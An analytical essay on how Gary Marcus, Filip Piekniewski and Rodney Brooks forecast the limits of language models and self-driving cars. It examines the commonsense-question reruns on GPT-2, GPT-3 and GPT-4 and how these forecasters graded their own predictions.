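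Marcus praised GPT-2's fluency, its ability to stay on a topic and its tolerance of typing errors. When he gave it a sentence about growing up in Rome, its continuation mentioned fluent Italian, although nobody had given it a list of countries and their languages. But it often went wrong when the continuation depended on tracking events. Given two trophies on a table and then one more, it put the total at five, and given four plates with one cookie each, it put the total at 24. It was also unreliable about less famous places, and continued a sentence about growing up in Mykonos with "I speak fluent Creole". On a pilot set of questions Marcus had presented at the NeurIPS conference a month earlier, GPT-2 got 20.6 percent right.

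Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told *The New Yorker* that perfect prediction of the next word would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus replied that people understand many sentences they could not have predicted. Shakespeare's audience probably didn't expect him to compare someone to a summer's day, but they understood him when he did. This shows that a listener can understand without predicting, but not that a program could predict perfectly without understanding, which is what Sutskever's claim rules out. To get the number of trophies right every time, a program has to count them somehow. Marcus's better evidence was that GPT-2 often got the number wrong.

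In *The Next Decade in AI*, published that February, Marcus (2020) wrote that he thought systems like GPT-2 lacked an internal model of the world, meaning a record of people and objects, where they are and how they relate, that is updated as things happen. Video games use simple ones to track each character's position, health and possessions. When Marcus asked GPT-2 where some clothes were after a trip to the dry cleaner's, it answered "at my mom's house", which is a place but the wrong one. Without detailed internal models, he wrote, AI systems "will forever resemble GPT-2", getting some things right but never becoming dependable.

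GPT-2's fluency was awkward for Marcus in one respect. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he had argued that some neural networks follow symbolic rules that nobody has visibly built in. An AI researcher who had admired the book objected in 2019 that Marcus was now ignoring this possibility. GPT-2 wrote long sentences in which the verbs agreed and the clauses fitted together. Either it had learned to combine the parts of a sentence by something like rules, or a program can write well without doing so, and either would be an important discovery about language. The objection is a good one about grammar, but it doesn't address the question about trophies, and the same researcher accepted that GPT-2 had no knowledge of the world.

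### Reruns on GPT-3 and the effect of the prompt

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer with early access to GPT-3, tried Marcus's questions on it in 2020. Another user repeated the exercise, reported the same results and concluded that Marcus had been wrong. This user began with a scene in which the physicist Stephen Hawking answers questions, even silly ones, clearly and correctly. GPT-3 then gave sensible answers about drinking acid and dropping an anvil on a foot. Asked about three plates with one cookie on each, it said there were eight cookies, but then wrote the user's next line too, which corrected the total to three.

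Gwern writes in *GPT-3* (2020) that a sample of a model's text can prove that the model knows something, but cannot prove that it doesn't. GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, and much of the text on the web comes from people who are joking, confused or telling a story, so a question on its own gives little indication that a correct answer should follow. In a July 2020 post also called *GPT-3*, Arram Sabeti likewise wrote that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work.

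OpenAI's own tests were open to this criticism too. Gwern reports that better prompts raise GPT-3's score on the Word-in-Context test from about chance to over 70 percent. OpenAI's researchers had attributed the low score to the network's design, but the prompt was probably a large part of the problem.

Gwern's rule is too generous on its own, though, because someone who tries enough prompts will eventually get the right number by luck. One user of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, needed about 20 attempts to get the right total for four plates with two cookies each. That is some evidence that GPT-3 could do the sum, but someone who didn't already know the answer couldn't have told which attempt was right.

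### The 157 tests behind "GPT-3, Bloviator"

OpenAI did not give Marcus access to GPT-3. He and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote new questions, which their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran in August 2020. MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator* presented six of the failures. In one, somebody accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continues, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 has a lawyer with stained suit trousers go to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned how words relate to each other and nothing about the world.

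They also wrote that a hundred times more input data had helped "only a bit". In fact, the number of parameters had grown a hundredfold, and the filtered web text only about fourteenfold.

Marcus and Davis published all 157 runs in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They had designed the questions to be hard. They had also tried them first in AI Dungeon and dropped any that the game answered reasonably, without recording how many. For these reasons they called the totals "essentially meaningless" and asked other researchers not to use the questions as a benchmark.

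The totals don't measure how often GPT-3 failed in general, because Marcus and Davis kept only questions that had already gone wrong in AI Dungeon. But that filter makes the successes more interesting than Marcus and Davis allowed. GPT-3 did well in 45 percent of the runs on those questions, so a single failure was a poor predictor of the next result.

Summers-Stay ran most of the questions twice, once with GPT-3 always choosing the most likely continuation and once with some randomness. For at least two of the six failures in the article, Marcus and Davis had marked GPT-3's other answer to the same prompt as a success. In one failure, the host of a dinner party saws the top half off a door to get a table through the doorway, but in the other run the host takes the table apart. In another, a cigarette used to stir lemonade keeps falling on the floor, and the story then turns to the founding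 of a cremation association. In the other run, the cigarette butt gets stuck in the glass. The article links to the full list, but someone who read only the article would think GPT-3 had failed these questions outright.

The grading was also strict. Marcus and Davis gave a failing grade to a continuation in which a restaurant customer without a spoon borrows a neighbour's, because nobody does that in a restaurant. They didn't give the questions to people for comparison, so it is hard to know what a good score would have been.

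Marcus and Davis expected readers to object that different wording would have produced better answers, and they gave an example. When they told GPT-3 that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, and asked it to choose between "dangerous" and "safe", it correctly called the grape juice safe, though it had an even chance of guessing correctly. They replied that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. This is a strong argument against relying on GPT-3, even given Gwern's rule, but a weaker argument that GPT-3 had learned nothing about the world, because a program with patchy knowledge would behave in much the same way.

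### Scott Alexander's reruns and the replies

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *My Bet* that the same dispute kept recurring. A company releases a model, a critic (usually Marcus) finds easy tasks it fails and says they require true intelligence, a bigger model does them, and the critic looks for new ones. Alexander gave nine questions that GPT-2 had failed to a newer version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked them. He gave it four and a half out of six on the questions from MIT Technology Review. He also asked similar questions to check that OpenAI hadn't just added Marcus's examples by hand.

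Alexander also showed that some of the questions were poor tests. GPT-3 still continued a sentence about growing up in Trenton, New Jersey, with "I speak fluent Spanish". Marcus had counted this as a mistake, since most people in Trenton speak English. But Americans seldom tell each other that they are fluent in English, so Spanish is a sensible guess at what a writer would put next. When Alexander wrote about the person's first language, GPT-3 answered English.

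A day or so later, Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reported results for nearly the whole 2020 set. The newer version succeeded on 40 of 80 questions, failed 32 and gave 8 flawed answers. Its success rate had risen only from 45 to 50 percent, although it gave far fewer bizarre answers. They found that some answers had improved and others had got worse, and pointed out that Alexander could not have found any deterioration because he had tested only questions that the older models got wrong.

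| Question | GPT-2 | GPT-3, August 2020 | GPT-3, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the clothes someone left at the dry cleaner's? | "at my mom's house" | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's |
| Six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. How many are there? | Seventeen | Seven | Five |
| What will toy soldiers probably do if you break the glass bottle they are in? | "follow you in there" | "be angry" | "break too" |

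Selection probably explains some of Alexander's result. GPT-3 had done well in 45 percent of runs on questions that had gone wrong in AI Dungeon, so a second attempt at six failures would be likely to produce a success or two even if the model had not improved. But the larger rerun is also too small to show whether it had. The standard error on the difference between the 2020 and 2022 success rates would be about 7 percentage points even if all 157 runs in 2020 had been independent, and many were near duplicates. A rise of 5 points is therefore consistent with no improvement or with a fairly large one. Davis and Marcus again marked strictly. When one answer suggested asking the waiter for a spoon and, if there were none, for a fork or a straw, they called it fine except for the fork and counted it as a failure. Elsewhere, Davis openly described the examples in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*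 (2022) as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure".

Alexander attributed the improvement to size, but OpenAI had also trained the newer version to follow instructions, which may explain more of the difference than size does. This training makes a model more likely to treat a question as something to answer, and much of the argument about Marcus's prompts had been about whether the models did so.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus conceded that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He still saw "zero qualitative change", because he thought the models had no real model of the world and so remained easy to break. He wrote that it mattered whether the general kinds of failure kept appearing, not what happened to particular strings of text. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find lots of errors in physical, temporal and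 causal reasoning within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4.

Alexander turned the bet down because he also expected GPT-4 to make mistakes. He put a 66 percent chance on a deep learning model making few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning before 2030, perhaps outperforming a ten-year-old. He thought that what people call a model of the world might be nothing more than deeper and deeper pattern-matching. He also tried Marcus's questions on a five-year-old, who scored 73 percent, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3. One child is a small sample, but few people would conclude from her mistakes that she had no model of the world, so Marcus cannot prove that a program has none by pointing to similar mistakes.

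Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist who had supervised Marcus's doctoral work, thought Alexander was misreading the purpose of the questions. Pinker saw them as tests of the hypothesis that human language works the way GPT-3 does, and a scientist testing a hypothesis doesn't have to keep using the same questions. He also had evidence that didn't depend on the questions, which was that GPT-3 needed training on about half a trillion words, or some 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become fairly good at language after three years.

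This is a reasonable defence of Marcus as a psychologist, but it helps him less as a forecaster, because a technology can succeed without working like a human mind. Pinker himself made this point about aeroplanes. He doubted that larger models would avoid the blunders, but added that avoiding them would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence. He said less cautiously that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs except as a demonstration. Within about a year, people were using its successors for both.

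### GPT-4 and leaked answers

*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) describes a rerun of the 15 questions Alexander had used. GPT-4 got all of them right when instructed to complete each prompt in 50 words or less.

| Date | Model | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | GPT-2 | Marcus's pilot set | 20.6% right |
| August 2020 | GPT-3 | 157 runs of about 80 questions | 71 successes, 16 flawed, 70 failures |
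| June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | Nine that GPT-2 had failed | 5 to 7 right |
| June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | Six that GPT-3 had failed | 4.5 out of 6 |
| June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 80 questions, nearly the full 2020 set | 40 successes, 8 flawed, 32 failures |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | The same nine and six | 15 out of 15 |

By then the questions had been public for about three years, and GPT-4 might have seen them in training. One commenter replied that the articles mostly contained the wrong answers, so reading them would not obviously help. However, MIT Technology Review had explained that the table should go through the doorway on its side and that grape juice is harmless. Another person changed the wording and context of a couple of the questions, and GPT-4 did just as well. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4 had not merely memorised the answers, because so few questions were changed.

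In the same discussion, users found that GPT-4 could still misidentify the third word of a sentence. One commenter blamed the way such models split text into tokens. Another doubted that this explained errors in counting words, because spaces separate them clearly, and guessed that the training text contained too few references to a word's position in a sentence. Under either explanation, the failure has little to do with a model of the world, but Marcus had predicted that there would be some failures on questions a child could answer.

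Later models were trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem step by step before answering. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a post from February 2025, argues that these reasoning models do much better on the kinds of task Marcus listed because they can check their own work, and that they are still basically language models. Marcus has said his main claim in 2022 was that purely scaling training data would not solve hallucinations or reasoning. That narrow claim is defensible, because companies did add something to scaling. But they added more training of the same networks, not the explicit models of the world that he had called for in 2020.

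### The image bet and Marcus's position since 2025

Alexander's 2022 post takes its title from a bet about pictures that he made with a commenter called Vitor, not with Marcus. DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that draws pictures from descriptions, often gave the features of one object to another. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought this showed that it lacked an internal model of the world. He and Alexander agreed on five descriptions, with ten pictures for each. Alexander would win $100 if, by June 2025, the best available program got at least one picture completely right for three of the five. Gwern would settle any disagreement.

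Alexander declared victory after three months. As he recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, professional image raters then accepted the pictures for only one of the five descriptions, so he withdrew the claim. The raters accepted two in January 2024. On 1 June 2025 ChatGPT-4o drew all five correctly, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. The 2022 episode is a good argument for outside judges, since an honest forecaster had graded his own forecast far too generously.

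In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that five pictures showed mastery of the underlying skill. The descriptions had been public for three years, and he thought a company could train a model to handle any specific known problem. Within minutes he found new descriptions that ChatGPT-4o got wrong. It tried four times to draw a row of five characters, including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, and never got all the details right. Alexander had also found a complicated picture that it couldn't draw correctly.

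Marcus also pointed out that many different mechanisms can produce the same output, so a single right answer is little evidence of how a program works. The same is true of a single wrong answer, yet in 2020 he had used lists of wrong answers to draw firm conclusions about what GPT-2 lacked.

By late 2026 Marcus had shifted his emphasis towards money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) still describes language models as unreliable and says studies have found little return on companies' spending. He concedes that things are arguably improving, but says they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions investors are putting in. This claim could hold even if a model answered every test question from 2020.

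### What the theory predicted

If Marcus meant that GPT-2's successors would keep failing these particular questions, he was proved wrong within about three years. But he may have meant only that they would keep making some mistakes of this kind. Correct answers to any list of questions can't refute that claim, because a model could still fail other questions.

In his writing, Marcus mostly made the claim about kinds of mistake. Neither of his essays from early 2020 says that the next model will fail a given question. In the Gradient essay, he calls GPT-2 an experiment on Locke's hypothesis that has failed "so far", which is more careful than Alexander's later summary that he had declared scaling a failure. The bet Marcus offered in 2022 was also about new errors. He therefore changed his criteria less than his critics said, although those criteria made it very hard for anyone to prove him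 wrong.

Later models' answers still count against part of Marcus's theory. In "The Next Decade in AI", he wrote that a system needs an internal model of the world to know where the dry cleaning is. GPT-4 answered that question correctly. Perhaps it had learned some internal model from text, in which case nobody needed to build one in. Or perhaps the question doesn't require an internal model, in which case GPT-2's failure was poor evidence that it lacked one. The only other explanation is that GPT-4 had memorised the answer, but its answers to the few reworded questions that people tried suggest that it hadn't.

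Marcus's practical advice has held up less well than his theory. In January 2020 he wrote that GPT-2 was a clear sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. GPT-3 appeared four months later, and a laboratory that had followed his advice by abandoning larger language models would have missed the most productive line of research of the next few years.

### A question set that would have been fair

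Marcus's pilot set of 2019 could have become a proper test. One commenter on the GPT-4 rerun argued that if some class of problems will stay hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark on which they keep struggling. Marcus and his critics could have agreed in advance on the kinds of question, such as tracking objects or predicting the result of mixing two liquids. People from both sides would then have written several hundred questions without trying them on any model first, and a third party would have kept them secret.

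More questions would make the score more precise. The standard error on a score near 50 percent is 5.6 points with 80 independent questions and 2.5 points with 400. Each question would need a clear instruction, so that nobody could blame the prompt for a wrong answer, and several attempts, so that the score captured reliability as well as the best answer. A group of ten-year-olds or adults could take the same test to show how people ordinarily score. Outside judges would mark all the answers without knowing which came from people. Marcus would also have had to name a score and a date, for example by predicting that no model trained only on text would match the ten-year-olds by 2025.

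Marcus's July 2025 prediction comes fairly close to this. He wrote that counterexamples like the ones he had just found would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in language models. He didn't define "easy", but he said he had found half a dozen in less than an hour, which would work well enough as a standard.

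## How Filip Piekniewski and Rodney Brooks reviewed their own forecasts

In 2018 Piekniewski and Brooks both promised to review their forecasts, and both did. Piekniewski published a review about every six months for the next few years, and Brooks has published a scorecard every 1 January. Their posts show how two well-informed sceptics reacted to GPT-2, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 before the importance of those systems was clear. Each chose what to count and graded his own forecasts, without an outside judge.

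### Piekniewski's reviews, 2018 to 2021

By October 2018, Piekniewski's AI winter post had nearly a quarter of a million views. He called this almost a proof that something was going on behind the hype, but it shows only that many people wanted to read about the subject. Tickets for the main machine learning conference had sold out within minutes, which he did not count against his forecast because hype lags behind events. Hype does lag in many bubbles, but he did not say how long the lag could last, and without a limit no amount of enthusiasm could count as evidence against him.

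Piekniewski handled one awkward result well. In his October review he noted that AI had still not solved Montezuma's Revenge, an old video game in which rewards are rare and hard to reach. OpenAI solved it within days, and he added a dated correction to the post. He added another in January 2019, when he learned that a laboratory at Uber had also solved it. After admitting that the game had been solved, he reasonably pointed out that OpenAI's program earned rewards for reaching situations it could not predict, which fitted his own view that machines should learn by predicting.

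He was less even-handed about Dota 2. He wrote that he could not care less about results in games, which would have been a reason to leave them out of his reviews altogether. But he reported OpenAI's defeat by human players with delight, and when a later version of the program beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, he left that out of his next review.

That next review came in May 2019, three months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. In *AI circus, mid 2019 update*, Piekniewski (2019) granted that GPT-2's text looked reasonable but could not see how anyone would use it for fake news or spam, "or really use it for anything beyond amusement". His complaint about access was fair, since OpenAI was still withholding the full model. But his doubt about fake news was undercut a year later, when readers in OpenAI's own experiment could barely tell GPT-3's news articles from those of journalists.

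Piekniewski also ridiculed OpenAI's finances. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told an audience that the company had no idea how it would earn revenue, and that it planned to build a generally intelligent system and ask it how. It was reasonable to find this absurd in 2019. In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a much more ordinary business than Altman had described.

None of this changed his mind, and he thought the bubble was already bursting. He saw the extravagant promises from OpenAI and Tesla as a "blowoff phase", the last steep rise in a market before it crashes, when the people with most to lose talk up their assets. He called a cut in AI spending by the government of Ontario the first serious frostbite of the winter. But companies also make extravagant promises in booms that continue for years, and Ontario accounts for a very small part of the world's spending on AI.

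In a November 2019 post, *AI update, late 2019*, Piekniewski called GPT-2 a gibberish machine that understood nothing of what it wrote. He also attacked OpenAI's robot hand, which could solve a Rubik's cube. By his account, the hand succeeded about 20 percent of the time after the equivalent of 12,000 years of practice. A conventional program chose the moves, and sensors inside the cube reported its state. He was right that the publicity had obscured these details. But earlier in the post he had dismissed a self-driving startup's plan to use the same kind of learning, arguing that it could work only in simulation. The robot hand weakened that objection, because it had learned in simulation and could turn a real cube, though clumsily.

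That month Piekniewski also published a post written largely by GPT-2. He gave the model passages from his older articles to imitate and added an introduction inviting future historians to decide whether they were impressed. The generated text began with an unnamed study from the summer of 2014 and moved on to the safety of public transport. It's a good illustration of GPT-2's weakness at staying with an argument. But it is only one sample from one model, and the dispute over scaling was about whether a larger model would do better.

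Piekniewski did not mention GPT-3 in his next review, published on 30 December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. GPT-3 was the most direct test of his claim that more computation had stopped helping. Obscurity is unlikely to explain the omission, because Fortune's *A.I. needs to get real and other takeaways from this year's NeurIPS* (2020) had reported two weeks earlier that the paper won a best-paper award at that year's NeurIPS conference.

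He did discuss AlphaFold 2, and gave two reasons for doubting it. The first was that protein folding appears to be NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case would also solve a huge class of other problems that most mathematicians think have no fast solution. He concluded that DeepMind had surely not solved it. He said he was no expert on proteins, and that weakened this argument. The NP-hardness result concerns the worst cases that a mathematician can construct, whereas AlphaFold 2 predicts the structures of natural proteins, most of which fold by themselves within seconds. A program can be right about nearly all of those without being able to handle every imaginable chain.

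The other reason was money. DeepMind had spent $649 million in 2019 and Google had forgiven it a loan of $1.1 billion. He left readers to decide whether its results were still impressive at that price. He compared these sums with the budget of a large university, but $649 million is less than a fifth of the $3.7 billion he gave for MIT. The cost of DeepMind's results also has no bearing on his 2018 complaint that its methods worked only in games.

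Piekniewski's judgement of individual companies was better. In 2019 he warned that Element AI, a Canadian startup, was in trouble because it was raising money without any increase in its valuation. In 2020 it was sold for $230 million, less than the $257 million it had raised. He was also right about Tesla, predicting in November 2019 that there would be no fully autonomous Teslas in 2020, and most likely none before 2024. Brooks, who checked the number of autonomous Tesla taxis every January, still counted none at the start of 2023.

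But Piekniewski's forecast covered more than Tesla. He thought that without a scientific breakthrough, self-driving cars could remain out of reach for decades, apart perhaps from slow services in small areas such as a university campus. By 2025 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was carrying passengers in five major American cities. It operates within mapped areas, as he expected, but these are much larger and busier than a campus.

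In May 2021, Piekniewski (2021) conceded in *Ai mid 2021. Self driving car meets reality* that the end of the boom had taken longer than he anticipated, but wrote that he was "still pretty convinced" it would come. He again left out GPT-3. He expected AI to replace cashiers long before drivers, because errors in a shop's camera system are unlikely to kill anyone. He had an interest in this forecast because he worked for a company that was building automated shops, but he disclosed it, and his argument about risk is sound.

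In his December 2020 review, Piekniewski repeated that the real AI winter would follow the failure of self-driving cars, and added that funding would then freeze for years. Something close to that failure happened in 2022. Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, described a significant loss of belief in self-driving cars during 2022. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo, after spending $3.6 billion, and Amazon gave up on its delivery vehicles.

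The freeze did not follow. OpenAI released ChatGPT about a month after Argo closed, and in January 2023 Microsoft announced an investment in OpenAI, reportedly of $10 billion. Self-driving cars had disappointed, but investors found another use of AI to fund. This is roughly what Brooks had expected in 2018, when he told LeCun that one bubble would burst and another would form around something different. The new investment counts heavily against the last step of Piekniewski's argument, that a failure in driving would bring down everything else, although a winter could still come.

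### Brooks on GPT-3

Brooks called his scorecard of January 2021 a boring update. He had predicted no big milestone in AI for 2020, and he found that there had been none. He classed GPT-3 among the year's "overhyped stupidities". He thought nothing from 2020 was like the original case for deep learning, which Geoffrey Hinton, one of its pioneers, could explain to a non-specialist in an hour. He also thought that in thirty years nobody would look back on 2020 as a special year.

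GPT-3 easily passes Brooks's test of simplicity. OpenAI made a language model a hundred times larger, and it could pick up a task from a few examples. GPT-3 lacked a new idea, but Brooks's own example of a milestone, the 2012 ImageNet result, lacked one in much the same way. Researchers had known how to train networks by backpropagation since the 1980s, and the surprise was how well a large network did with enough pictures and computation. It is hard to see why GPT-3 shouldn't count as a milestone if the ImageNet result does.

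He also argued that GPT-3 was really invented in 1956. That year Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two founders of the field, described an imaginary machine that stores a response to every possible input and looks up the right one. The machine would not think, but it would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse so well that people take it for a human. Brooks wrote that this machine was just like GPT-3 and had only needed bigger computers. A reader commented under the post that training the network was the hard part.

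The arithmetic is also against him. GPT-3 reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so even for inputs of only 20 pieces, the number of possible inputs is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

GPT-3's 175 billion parameters cannot store a separate answer for every possible input, so when it continues a new sentence sensibly it must be using some regularity it has learned. Brooks could still be right that these regularities fall far short of understanding. He cited the failures that Marcus and Davis had published, and those are better evidence for his view than the comparison with a dictionary.

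His boldest claim was that GPT-3's "random rants" would keep it out of any serious product. Less than six months later, in June 2021, GitHub opened its Copilot tool to a group of programmers. Copilot suggested code as they typed, and it ran on a version of GPT-3 trained further on code. At the end of 2022, ChatGPT, which ran on a later model from the same family, brought language models to the general public.

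In Brooks's defence, both products used models with additional training, and he may have meant only GPT-3 as it stood in 2020. He was also right about the unreliability. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, temporarily banned answers written with it because they often looked right but were wrong. But anyone who took Brooks's advice in January 2021 would have wrongly decided against building a business on GPT-3 or its successors.

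A year later, Brooks (2022) complained instead that technology companies were rushing language models to market, and listed copied code and dangerous advice among the consequences. These were reasonable worries about existing products, but he did not connect them with his earlier claim that there would be no such products. He had made that claim in a passage he labelled a rant, not in his table of dated predictions, so he never gave it a colour.

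Brooks marks a prediction green if it was accurate, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. By January 2023 he had 14 greens and one red. That is an impressive record, but it covers only the predictions in his table, and counting every forecast in the text as well would lower his score.

Brooks was generous in marking one of his predictions as correct. He had predicted that by 2020 the popular press would run stories saying that the era of deep learning was over. In January 2020 he thought reporters were not quite there. A year later he marked the prediction as correct, citing The Economist's report because it had "come to terms with" deep learning having been oversold. But deep learning could have been oversold without its era being over, and The Economist had called another AI winter unlikely.

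The red mark is for his prediction about investors. He had expected venture capitalists to need until at least 2021 to learn that adding deep learning to a business idea does not guarantee a return, and he admitted that many had worked it out sooner. He said he had written the prediction in frustration and called it stupid. This was an easy error for a sceptic to admit, because many investors had come round to his view sooner than he expected.

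### The "next big thing" beyond deep learning

Brooks's best-known success is his prediction that AI would have a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning, no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. In his yearly comments, he came to identify it with large language models.

| Scorecard | On language models | On the next big thing |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | GPT-3 is a mirage | No real candidates yet |
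| January 2022 | Something is going on, but less than people imagine | The candidates all derive from deep learning |
| January 2023 | ChatGPT is unpredictable, and people should calm down | Many people are converging on "neuro-symbolic" AI |
| January 2024 | They became the big thing during 2023 | The prediction has come true |
| January 2025 | He had no idea in 2018 that it would be them | It came true, with some luck on the date |

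"Neuro-symbolic" AI combines neural networks with the explicit symbols of older programs, roughly as Marcus had recommended. Brooks saw a "whiff of possibility" in it a month after ChatGPT appeared, and suggested that ChatGPT might count as an example, but he didn't expect the approach to last.

Brooks (2024) then declared his prediction correct. By March 2023, he wrote, it was clear that large language models were the next big thing he had predicted. He had also said in 2018 that papers about it already existed, and the paper that introduced the transformer had come out in June 2017. He admitted to some luck on both points. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) also listed the prediction as fulfilled.

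There is a good case that Brooks's prediction came true. Researchers in 2018 disagreed about where AI would go next, and most of them would not have named language models. Five years later politicians were talking about them. In 2022 Brooks explained that his prediction was about whatever would replace deep learning as the field's fashionable topic, and he listed earlier fashionable topics, such as Bayesian inference and heuristic search. Neural networks had already been in fashion three times. A prediction about fashion can come true even when the new fashion grows out of the old one, and "ChatGPT" did replace "deep learning" as the popular term.

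In January 2022 Brooks looked at the leading candidates, which were transformers, large general-purpose models and learning without labels, and found that all of them derived from deep learning. He wrote that if nothing else emerged, he would "probably have to give [himself] a bad grade on this prediction". Nothing else did, and ChatGPT combines all three candidates, as a large, general-purpose transformer that learned mostly from unlabelled text. In 2024 he gave himself a good grade without mentioning the standard he had set in 2022.

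Brooks also predicted in 2018 that before 2023 there would be many claims to have found the next big thing in AI, and that none of them would pan out. In 2020 many people made such a claim for GPT-3, and Brooks compared them to members of a cult. If large language models are the next big thing, those people were right, and earlier than he had predicted anyone would be.

| Part of the prediction | Outcome | Correct? |
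|---|---|---|
| General agreement comes between 2023 and 2027 | Agreement on language models in 2023 | Yes |
| Papers about it already exist at the start of 2018 | The transformer paper, June 2017 | Yes |
| It lies beyond deep learning | Language models are deep networks | No |
| Earlier claims to the title fail | The claims made for GPT-3 in 2020 held up | No |

Brooks could reply to the last point that ChatGPT won general agreement and GPT-3 never did. That is true, but ChatGPT was a descendant of GPT-3 with further training and a convenient way to use it, so the people who had pointed to GPT-3 had picked the right technology. There isn't much of a reply to the third point. Brooks correctly predicted when the field's attention would move but overestimated how far it would have to move. That error matters more here than his correct timing, because his prediction was one of several from 2018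 that deep learning would soon need a replacement.

He could have avoided this error by writing "supervised learning" instead of "deep learning", as LeCun suggested. The third row of the table would then have been a yes.

The later posts make his generous reading harder to maintain. Brooks (2026) wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* that AI's recent successes rest on "linear threshold systems, developed by 1960", meaning the simple units that make up a neural network. By this description, language models and the image classifiers of 2012 belong in the same category. He now expects researchers to produce several candidates for something well beyond such systems, but no clear winner by 2036, whereas his 2018 prediction, read strictly, promised a winner by 2027.

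Brooks has a better claim to credit for a prediction that gets less attention, in which he named an ability and two dates that were both close. He predicted that a conversational program that kept long-term context and did not obviously repeat itself would appear in the laboratory no earlier than 2023 and be in use in 2025. In January 2024 he judged that half of this had happened, because people could now speak to ChatGPT and it did not repeat itself in obvious ways, but it had no memory beyond the current conversation. The next month, OpenAI began testing a memory that carries over between conversations.

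### Brooks and the driverless taxi

Brooks has needed his own definitions most in reviewing his taxi forecasts. In January 2019 he wrote that "driverless" meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". This was a reasonable requirement, because the point of a driverless taxi is to save the driver's wages. He has since used the definition to rule out most of the services that companies announced.

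In May 2022 Brooks took three rides in San Francisco with Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. He described the service as truly driverless, though it took twice as long as an ordinary taxi, and congratulated the company. He took almost forty more rides in 2023. That November the *New York Times* reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations staff per vehicle, who stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive replied that its cars had remote help only 2 to 4 percent of the time, and that the staff figure included people who cleaned and charged the cars. Brooks wrote that the company had fooled him, and he withdrew the credit he had given it for running a driverless service.

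He used the definition properly. He had stated it years earlier, went to look for himself, and changed his verdict when new facts came out.

Waymo is a harder case for Brooks. He had predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. A passenger who takes a Waymo across San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat would probably say that this forecast was wrong by most of a decade. Since the start of 2025, Brooks has had a category for such cases called "hemming and hawing". He explained in July 2026 that it covers achievements that look like something he said would take much longer but are not what everyone had been promising.

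He supported this with a list of Waymo's human helpers. Customers can call an agent, remote staff can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and casual workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. The remote staff are relevant to his definition, but the people who shut doors are not, because closing doors is not part of driving. If the reason for the definition is the cost of labour, the relevant measure is the number of cars each worker can look after. Brooks seems to agree, because he wrote in January 2026 that the rate of human intervention would be the key measure. A threshold for that rate would be a better test than a special category.

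He has sometimes loosened the definition in ways that made his forecasts easier to prove wrong. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of America's 100 largest cities before 2028, and in July 2026 he said he would count services like Waymo's. This put his forecast at little risk, because Waymo planned to expand from five cities to ten that year, and he saw no chance that it would reach 50 in 2027.

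Brooks reads "driverless" strictly, so a taxi that gets some remote help doesn't count, but he reads "beyond deep learning" loosely, so a deep network counts as the "next big thing". Each reading can be defended, but both favour his score. He promises never to edit the original post, so readers can check his scoring against it. His recent tables give 2021 as the earliest date for a restricted taxi service, but the original date was 2022. This looks like a copying error and doesn't change the result under his definition.

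### Ways to absorb a contrary result

Between them, Piekniewski and Brooks used most of the ways a forecaster can respond to an unwelcome result. None of these responses is dishonest in itself.

| Response | Example | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing more time | Piekniewski in 2021 on the end of the boom | The forecaster names a new date |
| Leaving the result out | Piekniewski on GPT-3 | The result has no bearing on the forecast |
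| Reclassifying the result | Brooks on taxis with remote helpers | The definition came before the result and also applies when it hurts |
| Moving to another claim | Piekniewski on DeepMind's spending | The forecaster first says how the old claim turned out |
| Reading success as a late sign of a bubble | Piekniewski's "blowoff phase" | The forecaster has said what a healthy boom would look like |
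| Conceding | Brooks on investors | Always, though some concessions cost more than others |

Reading success as a sign of a bubble is the most tempting of these, because it lets forecasters count evidence against their forecasts as evidence for them. Brooks did it too. At the end of his January 2024 scorecard, in which he declared language models the next big thing, he told readers to get out their thick coats because another AI winter might be just around the corner, but it has not arrived in the nearly three years since.

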